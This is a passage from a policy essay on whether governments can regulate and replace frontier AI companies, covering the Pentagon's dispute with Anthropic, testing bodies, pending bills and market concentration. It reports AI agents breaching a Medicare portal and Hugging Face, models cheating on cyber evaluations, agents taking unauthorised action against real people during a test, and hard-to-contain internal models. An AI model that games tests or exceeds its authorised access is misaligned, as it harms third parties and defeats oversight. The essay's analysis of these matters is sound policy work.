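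The D.C. Circuit showed similar concern in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

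One reply is that the Pentagon can escape a veto by buying from someone else, as it did. The government answers that Claude could still arrive inside a contractor's product. The majority accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely rather than investigate every contractor's use of it. Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules also cover subcontractors. Once the government has debarred a company, contractors generally cannot give it subcontracts worth more than $45,000. Debarment is slower, though, because the company gets a chance to defend itself.

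TechNet and three other groups, filing as Industry Trade Associations (2026), supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Trade associations had told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Anthropic argues much the same in its rehearing petition, saying that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

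The uncertainty also affects other companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries after the February orders. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might do this even if the law let it keep using Claude for civilian work, because separating civilian from military use is expensive and a mistake could lose it a military contract.

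A broad power to exclude suppliers could also make the government more dependent on those that remain. If AI companies decide that military work is too risky, the Pentagon will have fewer suppliers, and each will be harder to replace. That hasn't obviously happened yet, since OpenAI and xAI quickly took Anthropic's place.

### Compelling a company to supply

Under the Defense Production Act, a company must accept the government's priority orders, and wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. These powers keep the service running for the government, but other customers may have to wait. Congress has to renew the main powers periodically.

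Courts have interpreted the Defense Production Act broadly. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over airliners that arrived late during the Vietnam War, when the manufacturer was giving priority to military orders. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Act covered even informal government requests for priority, and it overturned the damages awarded to the airline.

It is less clear that the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its two limits. The Act's implementing rules let a company reject an order if the buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the product. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is a regular term of sale. The government could reply that it wanted a product Anthropic already sold, because the policy was only a contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on the Pentagon's systems.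 The government's case would be weaker if it wanted Claude to do something its training prevents, because Anthropic would then have to build a different model.

Hegseth threatened to use this Act or to declare the company a security risk. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the first treats the company as essential to national security and the second as a danger to it. Taken literally, the threats don't conflict, because an army that depends on one supplier has more reason to fear that supplier's unreliability.

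The remedies are much harder to reconcile. If officials feared that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models, ordering the company to train more of them would make no sense. Anthropic made a similar argument about the phase-out, in which the Pentagon required up to six more months of Claude while forbidding contractors to use it. The Pentagon can reasonably answer that stopping at once during a war could have been more dangerous than continuing. But that answer makes it harder to argue that the danger was too urgent to give Anthropic notice first.

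Lin treated the contradiction, Michael's "very close" email and the government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that the officials were not sincere. The contradiction is more convincing as evidence of insincerity than as a point of logic.

### Seizing a company

On April 8, 1952, hours before a steelworkers' strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The United States was fighting in Korea, and Truman said a stoppage would endanger the troops. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, often called the Steel Seizure case, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3.

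Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president could seize the mills only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gave him the power, and that neither did. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents this power in labour disputes and had decided against it. In an opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

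In the Steel Seizure case, the Supreme Court did not treat the government's real dependence on steel as a source of legal authority. A president who seized an AI company on the same grounds would have the same problem. Anthropic cited the case against Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Claude, but Judge Lin was not persuaded that Trump had exceeded his powers. The order was very different from a seizure because it told agencies what not to buy and did not take over a business.

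Congress can authorise a seizure, and to some extent it already has. The Defense Production Act originally let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 law on the military draft still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. That law refers to "articles or materials", so a court would have to decide whether those words include a trained AI model. The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to pay the owners fair compensation, which for a company like Anthropic could exceed a trillion dollars, and the engineers could still resign.

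### Lawful does not mean affordable

The law does not require an agency to have a replacement ready before it excludes a supplier. The Pentagon could lawfully have left itself without Claude or a replacement in the middle of a war, and avoided this only by phasing Claude out gradually. Even a very dependent government could fine a supplier without serious harm to itself, but it would first have to prove an offence.

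Dependence can also weaken the government's legal position. If officials call a product dangerous but keep using it, the supplier can cite that use as evidence that they don't believe their own claim. This evidence helped Anthropic before Judge Lin, but Anthropic still lost in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority upheld the exclusion even though the Pentagon had not finished removing Claude.

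## Do governments know enough to regulate AI companies?

A company may go unpunished because officials did not notice its offence, rather than because the government depends on it. To regulate an AI company, officials have to see what it is doing, understand it, decide in time, enforce the decision, and keep the government's own work going if there is a dispute. Few governments are good at all of these. Britain can test the strongest models but has no AI law that would let it keep one from being released. The United States forced two of Anthropic's models offline three days after their release, but it spends very little on testing.

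### Seeing what companies do

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI model working on a task by itself, breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

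OpenAI's share of the blame depends on when it learned of the intrusion. Australian officials apparently missed it too, which is a failure of ordinary computer security. But the law also has a gap, because data breach laws generally require a report from the organisation that held the data and not from the intruder, who is usually a criminal in hiding. An AI company is easy to find, has a record of what its agent did, and may well be the first to know about the breach.

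Australia did not punish OpenAI that summer because officials did not know there was anything to punish. Its inaction is therefore not evidence of whether the country depends on the company too much to punish it.

Governments may know even less about models that companies have not released. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. An inspector who looks only at released models would miss them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, not working for a customer.

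### What companies already have to report

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

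These duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model it uses only internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover internal use. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. They must also publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

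California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law would probably not have helped Australia. Its definition of an incident covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways, so a breach with minor effects is unlikely to count. Companies send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to share them with the Australian government.

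### Measuring the strongest models

The best evidence that a public body can understand frontier AI comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023. In November 2026 it tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

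AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models are capable of, which is more than an ordinary customer could get them to do. The gap between the old model and the new ones is stronger evidence, provided all three models had the same advantages.

The test also let a government check a company's judgement of its own product. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can, roughly, attack many well-defended systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. AISI concluded that its results supported a "Critical" rating for both new models. But OpenAI wrote the definition, and no British law specifies what should happen to a model that meets it. OpenAI launched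 GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the test, and AISI published its results roughly two weeks after that.

Testing costs far less than training. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that $10 million on computing and infrastructure for research about every four and a half hours, and the equivalent of AISI's annual budget about every day and a half. AISI still measured the strongest models on its budget. It had more than 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

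Government tests can be misleading or unsafe, though. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can pass a test without having the ability being tested, so someone has to check how it got its answers. Later that year AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A public tester can evidently lose control of a model much as a company can. AISI changed its security but acknowledged that more work remained.

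### The American centre

The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

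Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others thought that being nearer the president might bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether the findings have been softened if the centre does not publish them.

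The centre's decline is poor evidence that AI companies wanted an ignorant regulator, since OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may prefer one competent federal tester to dealing with many states, or may want help finding dangerous flaws.

Legislators also need to understand what they are regulating. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of what AI would do made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. The study does not show that the senators believed these accounts. Industry experience is also a poor guide to a witness's views. At one of the hearings, which was for insiders, several witnesses criticised companies they had worked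 for.

### Deciding in time

Regulators who act early have little evidence, and those who wait for more may find that change has become expensive. Chesterman discusses this dilemma, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Fast progress makes the dilemma worse because the evidence goes out of date.

AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length models could manage with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. If d is the doubling time in months, then over t months the task length grows by a factor of

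2^(t/d)

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks AI models can complete would have slightly more than doubled before the test was ready. Over 18 months it would grow about fourteenfold, or nearly fivefold at the slower rate. These figures cover a narrow set of cyber tasks, and growth could slow, but they suggest that a rule might be well out of date by the time it took effect.

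Congress has been slow to act on AI. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The executive branch can act much faster, as the Commerce Department did with its June order against Anthropic. Acting that quickly is useful in an emergency, but companies get little idea of how to avoid the next order.

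### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would give the US government more capacity to regulate AI companies. None had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

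| | Who would test models | Main new power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approving advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Setting safety standards, and limiting how fast capabilities grow |

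The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revision would allow stronger state laws, but Jay Obernolte, the original bill's Republican sponsor, has not formally joined it.

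The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would use independent testers, which is probably the quicker way to start because some of these organisations already exist. But the government would learn about models second-hand and might struggle to judge whether a tester had done a good job. The SAFE AI Act would build expertise inside the government. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so they would see unreleased systems that an inspector of finished products would miss.

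Placing ten government evaluators in each of six companies, at $400,000 a person, would cost $24 million a year. That is more than twice the American centre's current budget but a trivial sum for Congress. Finding sixty people with the right skills might be harder than finding the money, because AI companies pay so well.

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, but think timing is its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. All three proposals will also have to be reintroduced when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law that month, most of it would not apply until July 2028. Until the evaluators were in place, an official deciding whether to order a halt would depend largely on what the company disclosed.

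### Enforcing a decision

European officials have the strongest formal powers over frontier models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or about 18 minutes of the same company's turnover. California can also use other laws, as its suit against OpenAI shows, but SB 53 alone would hardly deter a company of that size.

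The Commission also needs staff to use its powers. Its AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists, and frontier models were only part of their work. The powers are a few months old, so they have not yet been seriously tested.

The US government relies more on promises. In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His AI task force and company leaders have now set deadlines for four goals of the pact, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a nonbinding accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. This is much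 faster than legislation. But by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, and a company that misses a nonbinding deadline breaks no law.

Better monitoring makes a threat more credible even if the penalty stays the same. The hypothetical agency that had a second supplier ready could not credibly threaten removal, because it could confirm compliance only 40% of the time. Its threat would have been credible at 44%, and a small testing team could plausibly raise the rate by that much.

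### Keeping the state's own work going

The Pentagon kept working while it replaced Claude, so at least one very large customer can switch suppliers. Government testers are more vulnerable in a dispute, because the company they are studying can shut them out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as "voluntary collaborations". If a British regulator used AISI's results to fine OpenAI, the company could respond by withholding its next model from the institute just when the government needed to know more. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. A legal right of access would remove this worry, and the European Commission already has one.

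Without the companies' help, AISI could still learn something about AI capabilities by testing open-weight models. In July 2026 it found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It could therefore estimate what an older closed model can do, but not what a company's unreleased model can do.

Some governments are also accepting help from companies they may need to restrain. Britain is putting £100 million into a national AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If the companies give the full amount, two-thirds of the lab's support from these three sources will come from them. The lab may do valuable work that Britain could not otherwise afford, but ministers would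 have to consider its future before quarrelling with either company.

### Banks, aircraft and reactors

Optimists reply that governments have learned to supervise industries they at first knew far less about than the companies did. The US government began examining national banks in the 1860s, when it knew little about their loans, and examiners now work inside the largest banks all year. In 1926, Congress passed the first federal law on air safety, 23 years after the Wright brothers flew. In both industries, inspectors became useful without being better bankers or engineers than the people they inspected. They needed the right to see records, a rule requiring companies to report trouble, and the power to stop dangerous activity.

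AISI has learned faster than either group of inspectors. It went from nothing to measuring the strongest models in three years. Other governments lack mainly money and legal access, and a legislature can provide both.

Aviation also shows that a government can act against a company it needs. Boeing is the only large American maker of airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still grounded its 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Airlines had other aircraft to fly, so the grounding was expensive but bearable. The case is less reassuring about government expertise, because the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work and grounded the plane only after many other countries had.

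Nuclear power is a weaker precedent because the US government started ahead of industry. It built the first reactors itself and owned all the country's nuclear fuel until 1964. No government has that kind of head start in frontier AI. But the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because they conflicted. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could face a similar conflict, since its name includes both standards and innovation.

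Regulators often learned from disasters. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933 before Congress created federal deposit insurance. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although countries agreed to protect the ozone layer much more quickly. The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage, and legislators have already responded with serious bills. This is mildly encouraging, although passing those bills will be much harder than introducing them.

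The largest difference is the speed of change. An airliner design can stay in service for decades, so it makes sense to spend several years certifying it. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models only a few months old, so a year-long review would finish after most customers had moved to newer models. Banks also change their products quickly, which is one reason examiners look at how a bank manages its risks as well as at individual loans. AI regulators could similarly watch how a company trains, tests and guards its models. A duty to report break-ins within three days would still work for next year's models, but a law requiring companies to pass a particular test might be out of date before it took effect. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

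## Does competition keep AI companies replaceable?

Premise 2 of the erosion argument is that a state cannot quickly replace a frontier AI company. One objection is that several competing companies already sell models about as good as each other's, so a state would not have to wait for someone to build a substitute. A company that refused a government's terms would lose the work to a rival. On this view, no single company can force a government to accept its demands, however much the government uses AI.

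### How close the leaders are

The lead in one index of AI models passed from Anthropic to Google and back within three weeks. The index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's best model had 50. About a week later, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 60, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026). Anthropic then retook the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. By November 17, OpenAI had overtaken Google for second place, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

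Models' rankings also depend on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as bad at software engineering. In the October index, five companies each had a model that led at least one of the nine tests.

This is good evidence that the leading companies are close overall, but an agency buys a model for particular work. On the index's hardest physics questions, GPT-6 Astra got 72% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 61%. Judged only by right answers, Claude would be about 85% as good as the model it replaced, and that gap might matter much more to a physics laboratory than to a press office.

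Competition also does little to shorten the wait for a replacement. Close rivals raise q, the quality of the substitute, in the formula for the cost of removing a supplier. But the wait and the cost of moving depend on security approvals and rewriting software, which is why the Pentagon took seven months to replace its supplier even with several good models to choose from.

### How far behind open-weight models are

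A government that trusts none of these companies can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

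Closed models have improved so quickly that even a three-month lag can mean a large gap in capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, 19 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis switched to a new version of the index with harder tests, most of which have private questions or answers. Harder tests leave more room for the best models to pull ahead. Private questions and answers also cannot have leaked into a model's training data, so the older index may have overstated how close the open-weight models were.

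Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, by six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment in July of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. The testers set 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. The most capable closed models managed the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3 got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference.

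The lag may hardly matter for routine work. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can finish. It finds that either kind will do for tasks that take under eight hours. A tax helpline could therefore run on a model several months old, but a cyber unit would be at a disadvantage if its opponents used newer ones.

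*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) took the competition argument much further in March, arguing that models had become a commodity because extra spending on training was producing smaller and smaller improvements. That claim now looks weak, because OpenAI's newest models far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the British institute's hardest simulated network. But Grogan also argues that a supplier cannot take a model's weights away from a government that holds them, which remains true whether or not progress slows.

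### Why economists expected fewer companies

Close competition at the frontier is a little surprising, because the economics seem to favour one or two very large companies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, start from the difference between training a model, which costs a great deal once, and running it for one more customer, which costs very little. If F is the cost of training, N the number of tasks customers want and c the cost of running one task, then

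average cost per task = F/N + c

Suppose training a model costs $3 billion, running a task costs $1, and customers want 3 billion tasks. A single company could do the work for $2 a task. Three companies that split the customers equally would each have to train a model, so their cost would be $4 a task. The largest company can undercut the others because its cost per task falls as it does more tasks, which economists call an economy of scale. A market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could is a natural monopoly.

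Vipra and Korinek also find some economies of scope, meaning that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than separate companies could make one each. Talent, data and computing power are scarce, and the first company to enter a market has an advantage. They conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, while competition among less capable models would be intense.

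Three years later, the second half of that conclusion looks right, but the first half looks premature. One explanation is that investors have funded several companies to do the same expensive work, which they may stop doing after a crash. Another is that running the best models is no longer so cheap. Artificial Analysis pays $26.54 per task to run Claude Fable 5.2 on its index. Anthropic's own cost may be much lower than that price, but the price suggests that c has risen. If c were $20 in the example above, the single company's cost would be $21 a task and the three rivals' $23, so its advantage would be rather small.

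But training costs are also rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $43 billion in three years, and few companies could pay for it. So Vipra and Korinek may yet be right about the frontier.

### Chips, clouds, models and applications

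A model is only one of the things an agency needs in order to use AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each layer of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers. It squares each company's share s of a market and adds up the squares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ s²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. Akimitsu's figures are from July 2026, and the last column is calculated from them.

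| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, of Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, of the Netherlands) | about 10,000 | 1 |

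The AI supply chain is more concentrated towards its start. One company supplies about 86% of AI chips, while models, which get most of the attention, are the least concentrated layer.

The figure for models probably overstates how competitive the market is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and its users are likely to find switching easy. For a Pentagon intelligence analyst in 2025, the relevant market was models approved for the classified cloud. That market had one supplier, so its score would have been 10,000.

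The layers would also fail at different speeds. If ASML stopped selling machines, chips already in data centres would keep working, and a government would feel the loss slowly as the industry stopped growing. If a cloud company went down, the models it hosts would immediately become unavailable. Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control, so governments resort to export controls and subsidies.

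The cloud market is less concentrated, but its providers are hard to leave. In *Platform power in AI*, Luitse (2024) studied archived product pages and company blogs from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for 2017 to 2021. All three were combining rented machines, programming tools and ready-made AI services, so a customer who left would have to replace the tools as well as the machines. These companies have also invested in the AI developers that rent from them. Grogan reports that Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024 and that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Google funds Anthropic and provides it with computing power while competing with it.

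Most officials use AI models through applications. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that leaving one company's products can be expensive even when the underlying models are interchangeable. The Pentagon replaced the model inside Maven but kept Maven. When a software company can switch between models, the AI companies become easier to replace, but the software company itself may become harder to replace.

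### One company or the whole industry

The argument that competition keeps AI companies replaceable addresses dependence on a single company. If an army depends on the industry as a whole, threatening to switch companies works only on matters where they differ. They differed over the "any lawful use" clause, so the Pentagon could find others to accept it. But if every frontier company refused to let government inspectors see its unreleased models, switching companies would not get the government access.

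A legislature could still require inspections by law, and competition would make it harder for a company to resist by withdrawing its service. If one company withdrew in protest, its customers would go to rivals that had stayed, so it would hurt itself much more than the state. The state would face serious disruption only if all the companies withdrew together, which would be very expensive for them and might well break competition law. They can, however, lobby together against the law before it passes, which is fairly cheap.

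Rival AI companies also give less protection than they seem to when they share a supplier. Marciniak notes that several models may depend on the same cloud, chip supplier or distribution platform. Suppose an agency uses two AI companies. Each year, each company has a 1% chance of a long failure of its own, and any cloud has a 1% chance of one too. The agency has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing both companies in the same year if they rent different clouds, but about a 1 in 100 chance if they rent the same one.

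An agency may not know which of these positions it is in. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a public map of who supplies, funds and owns whom in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, using more than 13,000 documents to cover about 9,700 organisations. They warn that when there are few suppliers, a local failure can become a general one. But the map relies on news articles, press releases and company blogs, and misses private deals. A government with good lawyers could learn more by requiring its suppliers to disclose whom they rent from.

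### When a lead of a few months becomes a large one

This assumes that the leading companies will stay close. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, accepts that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for a couple of years. But Cotra worries that a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI greatly sped up AI research.

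The formula for the growth of task lengths also gives the size of a lead, if t is the number of months by which one company is ahead. At the British institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, a company with a three-month lead can handle cyber tasks about 1.6 times as long as its competitor can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 8 times as long, and if it fell to two weeks, 64 times as long.

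Cotra expects governments to need AI to defend themselves against AI, for instance to find flaws in software before attackers do. If one company's system were far ahead of every other, no rival's model would be good enough for that job, and the police and the army would have to rely on the leading company's AI even to defend against that same AI. The company might have trained it to obey its chief executive, or might keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. Premise 2 would then be true even for a state that could approve a new supplier overnight, because no other supplier could meet its needs.

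The argument requires research to speed up a great deal and the lead to last. Engineers change jobs and rivals copy what works, so a lead can shrink. The leading company also has to turn its better model into real power before anyone reacts. In June, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two newest models away from their users within days, and a company that rents its computing can lose it. Cotra could answer that officials can't act against a system they don't know about, and a company may not tell them about one it uses only internally.

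People who expect slower progress mostly reject the first assumption. A researcher with a hundred good ideas a day still has to test them on computers, and faster thinking does not build data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski think growth in frontier computing may already be slowing as power, capital and data run short. According to Akimitsu, a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that organisations take a long time to change how they work, however good the technology is. If they are right, a company three months ahead will have a slightly better product but not much more power.

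It is unclear which side is right. A shortage of computing matters less if AI finds ways to use it more efficiently, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The British institute has already shortened its estimate of the doubling time, which gives some support to Cotra's view, although the estimate covers only cyber tasks. Public rankings cannot settle the question, because a widening lead would appear first in unreleased models.

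Cotra thinks that keeping several AI companies level would worsen a different danger, that companies have too little time to check their models before release. A company six months ahead can spend some of that time checking that its model does what people intend and still release first, while a company one week ahead has at most a week. The company with the longer lead may still waste it. Vipra and Korinek made a similar point in 2023, when they wrote that competition might push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. Cotra also doubts that anyone could keep the companies level with much precision, and prefers other remedies, such as making companies sell any model they use internally.

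### Countries without a frontier company

For most of the world, competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google matters less than where the companies are based. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August 2026, report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Both figures come from an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Akimitsu's measure also shows this concentration. The producers of frontier models score around 500 when counted by organisation, like a market of twenty equal companies, but about 5,500 when counted by country, like a market of fewer than two.

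A European ministry could contract with three American companies and still have all its suppliers subject to the same government. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on general export powers that apply equally to other American developers. Lawyers noted that it was the first time the government had enforced export controls against the use of a running model; earlier rules covered shipments of chips or copies of a model's weights. Customers who reached the models through a cloud platform also lost access, because the order bound the developer. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners, so it could evidently restore access to some customers before others. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

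The order was aimed at a security flaw and lasted less than three weeks, so it is weak evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce an ally. American companies also earn a lot abroad and would fight a longer ban. Washington has another reason for restraint because customers who fear losing a service build their own. Europe paid for the Galileo satellites even though the United States, an ally, already offered GPS. But after June a ban is no longer hypothetical, and a finance ministry or a hospital system has to plan for what a foreign government is able to do.

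### The prosecutor's email

An earlier case involved much simpler software. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

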